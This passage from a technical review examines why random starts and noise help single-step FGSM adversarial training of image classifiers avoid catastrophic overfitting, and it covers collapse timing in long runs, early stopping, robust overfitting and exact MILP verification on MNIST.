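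The test does not rule out a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which variety matters only when the attack is a single step and the network can more easily learn to mislead it. De Jorge and colleagues measured how varied each method's perturbations of the same image were over several epochs by counting how many independent directions accounted for 90% of the variance. Early in training, before any method had collapsed, N-FGSM had the most varied perturbations, followed by ten-step PGD. FGSM-RS perturbations were only slightly more varied than those of zero-start FGSM. The two methods that avoided collapse had the most varied perturbations, but this is a correlation across four methods, and adding noise raises this measure whether or not variety is why noise helps.

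### How much a random start shortens the perturbation

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed that the random start works by shortening the perturbation, since FGSM-RS changes many pixel values by less than the full ε that zero-start FGSM uses.

The average reduction can be calculated by considering one pixel value whose gradient is positive. Its perturbation starts at η, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, and a step of size α moves it to η + α, or to ε if η + α would exceed ε. Both outcomes are possible for step sizes up to 2ε.

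With probability α/(2ε), the step reaches the limit and the final change is ε. This case contributes

$$\frac{\alpha}{2\epsilon}\cdot\epsilon^2=\frac{\alpha\epsilon}{2}$$

to the average squared change. In the remaining cases, the final change z lies between α − ε and ε, with uniform density 1/(2ε). These contribute

$$\frac{1}{2\epsilon}\int_{\alpha-\epsilon}^{\epsilon} z^2\,dz=\frac{\epsilon^3-(\alpha-\epsilon)^3}{6\epsilon}=\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}-\frac{\alpha\epsilon}{2}.$$

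The terms in αε cancel when the two contributions are added, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_i^2\big]=\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}.$$

A downward gradient gives the same result by symmetry. The square root of this average is the root-mean-square (RMS) change, a measure of the typical change to one pixel value. At ε = 8, in 255ths, it takes these values:

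| Attack | Step α | Average squared change | RMS change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, no step | 0 | 21.3 | 4.6 |
| FGSM-RS | 8 | 42.7 | 6.5 |
| FGSM-RS, recommended step | 10 | 50.5 | 7.1 |
| FGSM-RS | 12 | 57.3 | 7.6 |
| FGSM-RS | 16 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| Zero-start FGSM | 8 | 64.0 | 8.0 |

At α = 16, every value lands on the boundary, so FGSM-RS perturbations are as long as those of FGSM. The Euclidean length of a whole perturbation is close to the RMS change times √d, where d is the number of pixel values (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). The average length never exceeds this product, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found by simulation that the difference shrinks as d grows.

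The proof assumes that the random start is still uniformly distributed given the sign of the gradient. This may not be exactly true, because the sign could depend on the start. But one pixel value among thousands should have little influence on the sign of its own gradient entry, so the formula should be accurate unless the loss is extremely jagged.

### Why length matters to a one-step attack

FGSM chooses its direction as if the loss were linear. For a smooth loss with gradient g and matrix of second derivatives H, the loss near an image is approximately

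$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta.$$

FGSM makes the second term as large as possible and ignores the third. The size of the third term is at most half the largest curvature times the squared length of δ, so a short perturbation limits the error. Compared with zero-start FGSM, the recommended FGSM-RS setting lowers the average squared length by 21%, while the perturbation's average movement in the direction of the gradient falls by only 14%, from 8 to about 6.9. This setting therefore reduces the possible error more than it weakens the attack.

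The formula doesn't strictly apply to the networks in these experiments. They use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the loss has kinks where second derivatives don't exist. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured the error of the linear approximation directly, using 512 CIFAR-10 test images. They took perturbations at the corners of the ball and reset different fractions of the pixel changes to zero, which shortened the perturbations without reducing the largest pixel change. The error depended strongly on length for both an ordinary network and a PGD-trained one. It was much larger along FGSM directions than along random ones.

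These measurements start from the clean image, but FGSM-RS computes its gradient at the random starting point, so the linear approximation has to hold from there to the final perturbation. Averaging the squared distance between these two points in the same way gives α² − α³/(3ε). At ε = 8, its square root is 7.6 for α = 10, 8.5 for α = 12 and 9.2 for α = 16. The distance for zero-start FGSM is 8, which is more than for the recommended step of α = 10 and less than for the steps at which FGSM-RS collapses. The distance from the point where the gradient is computed therefore fits the step-size sweep at least as well as the total length does.

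### A shorter step without randomness

If the random start helps only by shortening the perturbation, a shorter step from the clean image should work as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained zero-start FGSM with a step of 7/255, which nearly matches the RMS change of FGSM-RS. They tested all three methods below at 8/255 with five seeds and used early stopping to keep a checkpoint from before any collapse.

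| Training attack | RMS change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-start FGSM, α = 8/255 | 8.0 | 36.35 ± 1.74% |
| Zero-start FGSM, α = 7/255 | 7.0 | 45.35 ± 0.48% |
| FGSM-RS, α = 10/255 | 7.1 | 45.60 ± 0.19% |

Shortening the step by one level raised robust accuracy by 9 points. The remaining gap of 0.25 points between the last two methods is about the size of the noise, so a network can reach the accuracy of FGSM-RS without randomness in the attack.

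However, early stopping hides any difference in stability. Clipping at 8/255 has no effect on a zero-start step of 7/255, so the middle row is the same as zero-start FGSM training at a radius of 7/255. In the radius sweep by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, zero-start FGSM stopped working above 6/255, so at least some of the networks in the middle row would probably have collapsed by the end of the 30 epochs. FGSM-RS at 8/255 finished the same schedule at 45.10%. The experiment shows that length can explain how robust these networks are before a collapse, but it is much weaker evidence that length explains why FGSM-RS avoids one.

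Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained zero-start FGSM at smaller radii without early stopping and found that the networks resisted attacks well beyond their training radius. They recommended a smaller step as the more direct way to prevent collapse. The drawback at large radii is that an attack with a short step never produces examples from the outer part of the ball.

In the MNIST ablation by Wong and colleagues, networks trained with the uniform start were far more robust than those trained with the R+FGSM start, although the full-step versions of both changed pixel values by the same average amount. Before clipping to the valid pixel range, the RMS change was 0.245 for the uniform start and 0.237 for the R+FGSM start. The less robust networks were therefore trained on slightly shorter perturbations, the opposite of what the length explanation predicts.

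Results on ImageNet at 6/255 conflict. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, FGSM-RS collapsed and zero-start FGSM did not, although the FGSM-RS perturbations were about 11% shorter. De Jorge and colleagues found the opposite, with robust accuracy of 0.08% for zero-start FGSM and 16.49% for FGSM-RS. They trained without progressive image sizes, which may have contributed to the difference. Neither group reports repeated runs at this radius, so the ImageNet results are poor evidence for or against the length explanation.

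### Longer perturbations that avoid collapse

De Jorge and colleagues designed N-FGSM by treating the noise as data augmentation, a random change to the training image that is separate from the attack. On this view, the attack starts from the noisy image, so there is no reason to clip the result to a ball around the clean image, and the noise doesn't have to fit inside that ball either.

Without clipping, the length is easier to calculate. If the noise is uniform between −r and r, the final change to a pixel value is η + α or η − α. Squaring it gives η² + α² plus or minus 2αη. The last term averages to zero because the noise is symmetric, and the average of η² is r²/3, so

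$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_i^2\big]=\frac{r^2}{3}+\alpha^2.$$

At ε = 8, the usual N-FGSM settings are r = 16 and α = 8, which give an RMS change of 12.2. The perturbations are thus about 1.5 times as long as those of zero-start FGSM and 1.7 times as long as those of FGSM-RS. N-FGSM still reached 48.12% robust accuracy, compared with 46.08% for FGSM-RS and 0.00% for zero-start FGSM. At ε = 16, its robust accuracy was 27.67%, while both of the others fell to zero. This is evidence against perturbation length as the cause of the collapse, because N-FGSM should then have collapsed sooner than either.

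De Jorge and colleagues also varied the noise and the step separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy over three seeds and, in brackets, the RMS change calculated from the formula.

| Noise range | α = 6/255 | α = 8/255 | α = 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±4/255 | 44.14% (6.4) | 47.93% (8.3) | 0.00% (10.3) |
| ±8/255 | 44.44% (7.6) | 48.16% (9.2) | 49.68% (11.0) |
| ±16/255 | 44.44% (11.0) | 48.12% (12.2) | 49.77% (13.6) |

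The only setting that collapses has an RMS change of 10.3, while all four settings with longer perturbations stay robust. In the right-hand column, widening the noise from ±4/255 to ±8/255 makes the perturbation longer and prevents the collapse. The middle column can be compared with zero-start FGSM, which takes the same step of 8/255 without noise. Adding noise of ±4/255 lengthens its perturbations from 8.0 to 8.3 and raises robust accuracy from zero to 47.93%.

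This also rules out the version of the length explanation in which only the distance from the point where the attack computes the gradient matters, because that distance is 8/255 for zero-start FGSM and for every N-FGSM setting in the middle column. Measurements by Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that random noise harms the linear approximation less than movement along the gradient does. This could explain at most why noise does no harm, not why adding it prevents collapse in a setting that collapses without it.

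Lengthening the perturbation does not by itself prevent collapse. When de Jorge and colleagues used a longer step without adding noise, training still collapsed. With noise of ±8/255, training worked at a step of 10/255 but collapsed at 12/255. FGSM-RS draws its start from the same range and gives the same result at both steps, even though clipping makes its perturbations much shorter (an RMS change of 7.6/255 instead of 12.9/255 at a step of 12/255). The largest safe step therefore seems to depend far more on the width of the noise than on the final length of the perturbation.

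Clipping mainly affects the strength of the attack. Removing the clip from the recommended FGSM-RS recipe gives N-FGSM with noise of ±8/255 and a step of 10/255. This change raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points, from 84.05% to 77.32%. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave robust accuracies within a quarter of a point of uniform noise in every cell of the table, which is further evidence that the training examples don't have to cover the ball evenly.

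De Jorge and colleagues also multiplied the FGSM-RS perturbation by random factors between 0 and 1 and found that this prevented collapse at every radius they tested. The scaling adds variety to the perturbations and cuts their average squared length to a third, so the result is consistent with both the variety explanation and the length explanation.

### A second test with noise on the image

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the same method by simplifying GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient penalty. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, they removed the penalty in stages until only the input noise was left. Their method adds uniform noise of up to 3ε to the image and then takes a full FGSM step. At 8/255, this gives an RMS change of 16.0, twice that of zero-start FGSM. Over five seeds, robust accuracy was 48.16%, compared with 45.34% for FGSM-RS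 and 0.02% for the zero start. They cite this as evidence against the claim that the random start works by making the perturbation smaller.

They also needed wider noise at a larger radius. At 16/255, accuracy was 16.36 ± 13.39% with noise of up to ε and 28.30 ± 0.21% with noise of up to 2ε. The large spread in the first result means some runs probably collapsed.

Niu and colleagues tested whether noise helps simply by making the training data more varied. They replaced the noise with three other kinds of augmentation at 16/255. Cutout blanks out part of an image, Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Robust accuracy was 0.00% with all three, compared with 29.40% with noise. All three change an image much more than noise does, so general variety in the training data is not enough.

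Niu and colleagues measured how similar the gradient at an image is to the gradient at a random point nearby. High similarity means that the loss is nearly linear in that region, so a single gradient closely approximates how the loss changes there. Training with noise raised the similarity, while the other augmentations did not, and the same was true in ordinary training with no attack. Noise therefore changes the network itself, and its benefit does not come only from a better choice of perturbation on each image.

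Another experiment kept the noise on the image and also restored a random start inside the attack, with clipping as in FGSM-RS. Robust accuracy fell from 48.16% to 46.36% at 8/255 and from 29.40% to 25.84% at 16/255, while clean accuracy rose. When the noise on the image already prevents the collapse, a clipped random start seems mainly to weaken the attack.

### Smoothing the attack's objective

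Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) explain the random start through the theory of optimisation. An algorithm that climbs a function by following its gradient can take larger steps when the function is smoother. On a jagged function, a large step can overshoot the peak and land somewhere lower. In *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*, they argue that random starts have the same effect as an existing technique called randomised smoothing, which replaces a function with its average over random shifts. (A defence that certifies robustness has the same name but works differently.)

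Applied to the attack, the technique replaces the loss at each perturbation with an average over nearby points:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{U}(-1,1)^d}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta+u\xi),y)\big]$$

Here u sets the width of the random shifts, and δ + uξ must stay inside the perturbation ball. The procedure becomes FGSM-RS if the attacker sets u = ε, draws one shift instead of averaging over many, and takes one gradient step from δ = 0.

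A function of one variable shows why averaging helps. If h is the original function, the slope of its average over shifts between −u and u is

$$\bar h'(t)=\frac{h(t+u)-h(t-u)}{2u}.$$

If the slope of h is never steeper than G, the slope of the average changes at a rate of at most G/u, even if h has sharp kinks. Doubling the width of the noise halves this limit, which makes larger steps safe.

As evidence, Chen and colleagues recorded how much each attack raised the loss during training on CIFAR-10. The increase with a random start was usually close to that of PGD training, while the attack with a zero start lowered the loss, which they took as a sign that the step had overshot. They say their explanation also accounts for the one based on length, because a nearly linear loss is very smooth and short steps need less smoothness.

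Their measurements do not establish whether FGSM's failure or the collapse came first. The two curves come from different networks, and FGSM would fail on a collapsed zero-start network whatever had caused the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's zero-start run, FGSM raised the loss almost as much as PGD until the collapse, so the step was not overshooting badly beforehand. A better test would run both attacks on the same network shortly before a collapse.

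Smoothing also does not guarantee that the single-step attack in FGSM-RS will work on a particular image. The gradient at one random start equals the gradient of the smoothed loss only on average, and FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry, which makes a single draw even less representative. An optimiser that takes many steps can average out these errors, but the attack takes only one.

Chen and colleagues noted that smoothing cannot go beyond u = ε while the perturbation must stay inside the ball. They therefore looked for starting points that shift the network's output in a random direction, and report that this made training more stable and more robust than a random start in the input. Finding these points takes extra computation, so the improvement may not come from smoothing alone. De Jorge and colleagues later removed the restriction by not clipping the perturbation, and their results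 are consistent with the smoothing explanation. Noise of ±4/255 was enough for a step of 8/255 but not 10/255, and noise of ±8/255 was enough for 10/255 but not 12/255.

De Jorge and colleagues give a related explanation based on noise over many epochs rather than a single draw. The network trains on a new noisy version of each image in every epoch, so the weights adapt to the loss averaged over the noise. Weights that make the output change sharply under small random changes raise this average, so training discourages them. Tramèr and colleagues had introduced their random jump to escape misleading peaks in the loss close to the image, whereas De Jorge and colleagues argue that enough noise keeps those peaks from forming. In their plots of the loss at the end of training, the surface was badly distorted for collapsed FGSM and FGSM-RS networks and nearly flat or evenly sloped for N-FGSM.

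This explanation fits the evidence better than the others. It accounts for the benefit of wide, unclipped noise and for the smoother gradients that Niu and colleagues found even without an attack. But it is less precise than the length formula, because it gives no way to calculate how much noise a given step needs. An experiment could distinguish this explanation from smoothing of the attack by computing the gradient at the clean image and adding the noise afterwards. If that also prevented collapse, the benefit would have to come from training on noisy images.

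In FGSM-RS, the noise makes a collapse less likely, and the clipping shortens the perturbation, which lowers robust accuracy but preserves clean accuracy. The noise can be no wider than the ball, which limits how much it protects against collapse. Chen and colleagues trained FGSM-RS ten times at the recommended step size with an ordinary stepwise learning rate. The best run reached 46.30% robust accuracy, but the average was 42.11%, which they attribute to failed runs. None of the ten runs can have scored zero with an average that high, so either the failures were partial or the reported accuracies come from checkpoints saved before a complete collapse.

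## Long training runs and the timing of collapse

Training runs with a stepwise learning rate normally last 100 epochs or more, several times longer than the 30-epoch cycle used for most of the CIFAR-10 results above. PGD training gains robustness from the extra epochs, but FGSM-RS usually collapses before the run ends.

### Runs of 100 epochs or more

Li and colleagues trained FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 with 25 random seeds, using the same 100-epoch schedule as for PGD. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of ten at epoch 50 and again at epoch 75. They stopped each run when it collapsed and recorded its best accuracy up to that point. All 25 runs collapsed before epoch 70, so the chance of a run surviving to the end is probably below about 11% (the 95% confidence limit).

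The runs that collapsed before epoch 50 had trained only at the high learning rate, and they were less robust than networks from the 30-epoch cyclic recipe. The runs that lasted beyond the first rate cut were consistently more robust than those networks. FGSM-RS can therefore produce a more robust network than its published settings do, but on this schedule there are fewer than 20 epochs between the rate cut and the collapse in which to save it, and some runs collapse before the cut.

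Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, compared zero and random starts over 110 epochs and recorded how often the training attack fooled the network. With a zero start, this success rate dropped sharply at epoch 20, and robust accuracy fell to zero at the same time. With a random start, the same thing happened between epochs 70 and 74. Two-step PGD training did not collapse during the 110 epochs.

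Jia and colleagues' best FGSM-RS checkpoint reached 73.81% clean accuracy but only 41.26% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. This is worse than the 30-epoch recipe, probably because their schedule keeps the learning rate at 0.1 until epoch 100, and the network collapsed long before it could train at a lower rate.

The delay was even longer in 200-epoch runs by Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*. Zero-start FGSM collapsed around epoch 30 and FGSM-RS around epoch 180, while PGD-7 remained stable. Each curve is an average of three runs.

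Zero-start training collapses at about the same epoch in each of these experiments, close to the epoch 23 that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded on a much shorter cyclic schedule. FGSM-RS collapses anywhere from before epoch 50 to epoch 180, so no fixed number of epochs is safe in every set-up. The timing is hard to explain by perturbation length alone, because FGSM-RS perturbations have the same average length at epoch 5 as at epoch 70.

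Training stayed stable for longer when the starting perturbation was carried over from the previous minibatch than when it was random. In the shorter runs of Wong and colleagues, the carried-over start had produced slightly less robust models. Jia and colleagues trained with it for 110 epochs, without the extra loss term in their own method, and robust accuracy peaked at 45.77% and ended at 44.39%. FGSM-RS took the same time to train and ended at 0.02%. The step sizes may have differed, since FGSM-RS uses 1.25ε and Jia and colleagues' analysis of the carried-over start assumes a step no larger than ε. A smaller step could account for some of the extra stability.

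Jia and colleagues trained FGSM-RS on ImageNet for 90 epochs at three radii. Accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack was 48.67% at 2/255, 32.66% at 4/255 and 0.00% at 8/255. Huang and colleagues had trained the same type of network for the same number of epochs, and their run collapsed at 4/255. Whether FGSM-RS collapses in a long run at that radius therefore seems to depend on smaller details of the training, or on the seed.

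### Brief collapses in a successful run

Most papers test a network once per epoch, which on CIFAR-10 means once every 391 weight updates. A collapse that lasted 20 updates would have about a 5% chance of coinciding with a test. Li and colleagues looked for short collapses by testing two 30-epoch FGSM-RS runs every 10 updates during the last five epochs.

One run collapsed around epoch 26 and never recovered. The other looked successful when tested once per epoch, but more frequent testing showed that its robust accuracy had also dropped suddenly, then returned within a few updates. Li and colleagues concluded that FGSM-RS works because it can recover from catastrophic overfitting, which it doesn't entirely avoid.

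In their explanation of the recovery, one-step attacks from the clean image stay harmless after a collapse, so the network learns nothing from them. A random start means the gradient is taken at a different point, where it may still lead to a harmful perturbation, and a few updates on such perturbations are enough to restore robustness. This usually works, but they suggest that recovery becomes less likely as training goes on, especially at small learning rates, until one collapse becomes permanent.

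To test this, they trained with FGSM without a random start on the 100-epoch schedule and measured PGD accuracy on held-out images every 20 updates. Whenever accuracy dropped suddenly, they trained on PGD examples for a few minibatches to help the network recover, then went back to FGSM. The network collapsed several times but recovered each time and stayed robust. An ordinary FGSM-RS run on the same schedule collapsed permanently after about 15,000 updates, or roughly 38 epochs.

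This is good evidence that one-step training can work without a random start if something else restores the network after each collapse, but weaker evidence that the random start itself works by restoring the network. In another run, Li and colleagues combined the random start with the PGD bursts and saw far fewer collapses than with the zero start. The random start may prevent collapses, or it may end many of them before the next test 20 updates later. Prevention would fit the evidence that training on noisy images makes the loss smoother. Testing after every update could settle the question by showing how many collapses begin with each start and how long they last.

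The brief collapse was also observed in a single successful run. The 2021 paper *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* states that networks rarely recover from collapse on their own. Both accounts can be true, because a test at the end of each epoch would mostly detect the collapses that last.

Li and colleagues turned the PGD bursts into a training method, FastAdv+, which keeps the random start and adds PGD only when accuracy on held-back data falls by more than 10 points. On CIFAR-10 it reached 48.43% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts (PGD-50-10), between their results for FGSM-RS and PGD. Training took 28 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM-RS and 166 for PGD. They also attacked a network just after it had recovered and found that its robustness was real. It classified 39.41% of images correctly under PGD-50-10 and 38.68% under FAB, one of the AutoAttack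 components.

They then used FastAdv+ for the first 70 epochs at a radius of 4/255 and switched to PGD at 8/255, stopping at epoch 78. This took 41 minutes and gave 53.09% robust accuracy, about 1.4 points higher than PGD training throughout. A small part of the gain came from the smaller early radius, which raised the accuracy of ordinary PGD training by 0.4 points. A one-step attack therefore seems good enough for most of a long run, provided the network recovers from its collapses and trains on a stronger attack at the end.

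### Tracking the collapse between epochs

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied permanent collapse in zero-start FGSM by training a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 100 epochs. Three seeds collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. In tests run once per epoch, validation accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Weights saved every 25 updates showed that most of this drop took about 75 updates, a fifth of an epoch.

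Pan found only a brief warning before the collapse. Pan measured the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack, which is 1 when the directions agree and 0 when they are unrelated. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 updates before the collapse. That is less than one epoch, so a test at the end of each epoch can easily miss the drop. None of the statistics Pan computed once per epoch gave a reliable warning.

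During the collapse, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% between two checkpoints 100 updates apart, while accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%. About 16% of the images that the network had classified robustly became vulnerable at least 100 updates before the typical image. On these images, the correct class tended to have only a small lead over the next one. In a second training run, images became vulnerable in a partly similar order.

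Pan also kept a running average of the weights, updated after every minibatch:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar\theta + 0.0005\,\theta$$

The averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the collapse. The network classified no better than chance unless the feature means and variances stored in its batch normalisation layers were recomputed on training images, because the stored values don't match the averaged weights.

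Averaging over many updates explains some of this stability. The average has a memory of about 2,000 updates, or five epochs, so the 75 updates during the collapse contribute less than 4% of it. The resulting delay cannot explain the whole effect, however. Pan examined 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark of Pan and Yao. In four of them, the averaged network collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the ordinary one, and in the other seven it was still robust at epoch 100. On CIFAR-100, the averaged network eventually collapsed in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the timing.

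Pan argues that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not correct the drift. To test this, Pan moves the weights in a straight line from the average weights to the current weights and recomputes the attack at each point. In networks that had collapsed, robust accuracy fell along the line by between 69% and 77% of its starting value, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level.

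The contrast may be smaller than these percentages make it seem. Training used label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads part of the target probability over the wrong classes. With ten classes, the smoothed loss can't fall below about 1.4, and a network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of only 2.3. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a change of 7.5% is a noticeable part of the range between those two values.

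These measurements apply to FGSM-RS only in part. Its permanent collapses look the same in epoch-by-epoch records, so its weights may well drift in a similar way. But Pan did not track FGSM-RS between epochs, and the 75-update fall and the warning before it may not be typical of a method that collapses much later. The brief collapse that Li and colleagues observed also suggests that an FGSM-RS network can recover. The random start is a likely cause, because it sometimes produces a harmful perturbation, which raises the training loss again.

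A robust weight average doesn't guarantee that a run can be saved, either. Pan tried resetting the weights to their average whenever validation robustness dropped by more than 8 points. This worked for a different one-step method, which adds two penalties to the loss. With zero-start FGSM, the average itself was slowly losing robustness, and with no limit on resets, the procedure reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs.

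### Early stopping and its cost

Wong and colleagues proposed a simpler safeguard. At the end of each epoch, the trainer attacks one minibatch of training images with five PGD steps from a single random start. If accuracy on the attacked images has suddenly dropped, the trainer stops and goes back to the network from before the collapse. Training images suffice for this check because catastrophic overfitting destroys PGD accuracy on them too.

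The test adds less than 1% to the computation of an epoch. With 128 images and a true accuracy of 45%, the sampling error is about 4 points, so a fall to zero is obvious but a drop of 5 or 10 points could be chance. Detecting a partial collapse would require more images.

Early stopping left zero-start FGSM with 38.86% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 71.14%, compared with 85.18% after the full run. FGSM-RS with the same step size was 14 points more accurate than the early-stopped model on clean images and 5 points more robust.

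The learning-rate schedule probably explains much of this loss of accuracy. Judging by their training time, the runs stopped at about epoch 19 of 30 on average. The learning rate was still about 0.15 then, close to its peak of 0.2, so the network missed the later epochs in which smaller updates improve accuracy. FGSM-RS with a step of 16/255 stopped at around epoch 22 and had a similar loss, with 70.93% clean accuracy.

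The benchmark by Pan and Yao gives a similar result for zero-start FGSM, although it averages the weights and runs for 100 epochs. The best checkpoint had 69.17% clean accuracy and 42.49% accuracy under 50 PGD steps. FGSM-RS results might also have varied so much in that benchmark because each seed stopped at a different stage, since a network that collapses late has had more time at low learning rates than one that collapses early.

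Xie and colleagues object that early stopping gives the trainer no control over when training ends, which makes it difficult to balance robustness against the risk of overfitting. Training has to stop when the collapse occurs, which may be before the network is fully trained. The timing also differs between seeds, as the 25 runs of Li and colleagues show, so it is hard to plan a schedule short enough for the learning rate to reach zero before the collapse.

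The test must also use a strong enough attack. During the collapse that Pan tracked, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while ten steps defeated the network. Three steps of that size can move a pixel value at most 6/255 from where the attack starts. Five steps were enough for Wong and colleagues to detect the collapses they describe, but a shorter test could make a collapsed network look unusually robust.

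### Robust overfitting

PGD-trained networks also lose robustness if they train for too long, but in a different way. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the network reached 56.8% accuracy on test images under ten PGD steps, but this fell to 48.6% by the end of training. They call this decline robust overfitting.

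Robust overfitting is much closer to ordinary overfitting than catastrophic overfitting is. The loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images rises. In catastrophic overfitting, PGD accuracy also collapses on the training images, because the one-step attack no longer produces effective adversarial examples. Robust overfitting also leaves the network with much of its robustness. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. The attack radius was 8/255, except for ImageNet, where it was 4/255.

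| Source | Training method | Dataset | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | PGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| Rice and colleagues | PGD | CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| Rice and colleagues | PGD | SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| Rice and colleagues | PGD | ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| Jia and colleagues | FGSM-RS | CIFAR-10 | 42.31% | 0.09% |
| Jia and colleagues | FGSM-RS | CIFAR-100 | 22.47% | 0.45% |
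| Jia and colleagues | FGSM-RS | Tiny ImageNet | 17.72% | 0.00% |

Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoints using the test images, so those figures are slightly optimistic. They found that lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the decline but did not prevent it, and also reduced the best accuracy.

Much of the damage comes from continuing to train after the learning rate is cut. Jia and colleagues trained with PGD for 110 epochs, only 10 of them after the first cut. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack fell only slightly, from a best of 52.60% to 52.27% at the end of training. On Tiny ImageNet, however, it fell by more than four points under the same schedule.

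One-step training can suffer from robust overfitting without collapsing, so robust accuracy needs watching in long runs even when catastrophic overfitting is prevented. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes 200-epoch runs of a one-step method that changes the shape of the attack and adds no noise. The networks never collapsed at 8/255 or 16/255, but they slowly lost a little robustness, and the paper recommends early stopping and cyclic learning rates to counter this.

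### Whether the recipe depended on its short schedule

Wong and colleagues trained for 30 epochs. FGSM-RS collapsed well after that point in the experiments of Jia and Xie and their colleagues, and also after it in many of Li's. On this evidence, the short schedule was part of why the recipe worked, as well as saving time.

The short schedule alone did not prevent collapse. Zero-start FGSM collapsed within the same 30 epochs, and on SVHN both starts failed in 15 epochs at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the random start usually delayed collapse long enough for the run to finish.

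The 15-epoch run that produced the headline 6-minute training time may not have needed the random start to avoid collapse. In the longer runs, zero-start FGSM did not collapse until epoch 19 or later. Wong and colleagues compared starting points in 30-epoch runs, so their results do not show whether a zero-start network would complete a 15-epoch cycle without collapsing. That could depend on the learning rate as well as the number of epochs, since the shorter cycle reaches low rates sooner.

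Li and colleagues suggest that low learning rates may increase the risk of collapse, but collapse can also happen without them. Jia and colleagues' FGSM-RS run collapsed after more than 70 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.1. Li and colleagues' example collapsed around epoch 38, also before any cut in the learning rate.

The short schedule lowers accuracy, and the FastAdv+ results help to estimate by how much. On the small CIFAR-10 network, training for longer with PGD bursts recovered 2.3 of the 5.6 points by which FGSM-RS trailed PGD. On the wide network it recovered 4.7 of 7.7 points, but on Tiny ImageNet it gained only 0.1 points. FastAdv+ also trains on some PGD examples, so these gains may slightly overstate the benefit of the extra epochs.

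## Exact verification and independent tests of the trained models

Nearly all the robust accuracies reported for FGSM-RS come from PGD attacks, which rely on gradients. One-step training can produce networks with misleading gradients, so PGD may overstate their robustness. Researchers have checked the results by mathematically proving the robustness of small networks and by attacking larger ones with AutoAttack.

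### Exact verification on MNIST

Wong and colleagues expected readers to doubt that such a weak training attack could produce real robustness, so they calculated the exact robustness of two small MNIST networks. They used mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a method for solving problems with linear constraints and some whole-number variables. Vincent Tjeng and colleagues had applied it to neural networks in 2017.

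The method suits networks built from ReLU units because each unit follows one of two straight lines. Suppose that a unit's input a can range from a negative value l to a positive value u as the image varies within the perturbation ball. The unit's output h = max(0, a) then satisfies

$$h \ge 0,\qquad h \ge a,\qquad h \le u\,b,\qquad h \le a - l\,(1-b),\qquad b\in\{0,1\}.$$

If b = 1, the constraints force h to equal a, and if b = 0, they force h to equal zero. The other layers are already linear, so a solver can search the whole ball for a change that gives a wrong class a higher score than the correct one, and either find one or prove that none exists. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the solver proves that no such change exists. No attack within the same radius can reduce accuracy below this value.

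Wong and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers, of 16 and 32 filters, followed by a layer of 100 units. They trained one copy with FGSM-RS and one with 40-step PGD, both at ε = 0.3 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and verified them at ε = 0.1.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy at 0.1 | Verified accuracy at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 99.20% | 97.53% | 96.8% |
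| PGD | 99.20% | 97.66% | 96.7% |

The two networks' verified accuracies differ by about 10 of the 10,000 test images, too few to say that either method is better. The PGD attack overstated robustness by 0.7 percentage points for the FGSM-RS network and by 1.0 for the PGD-trained one. The FGSM-RS network's robustness at this radius is therefore real and does not depend on misleading gradients.

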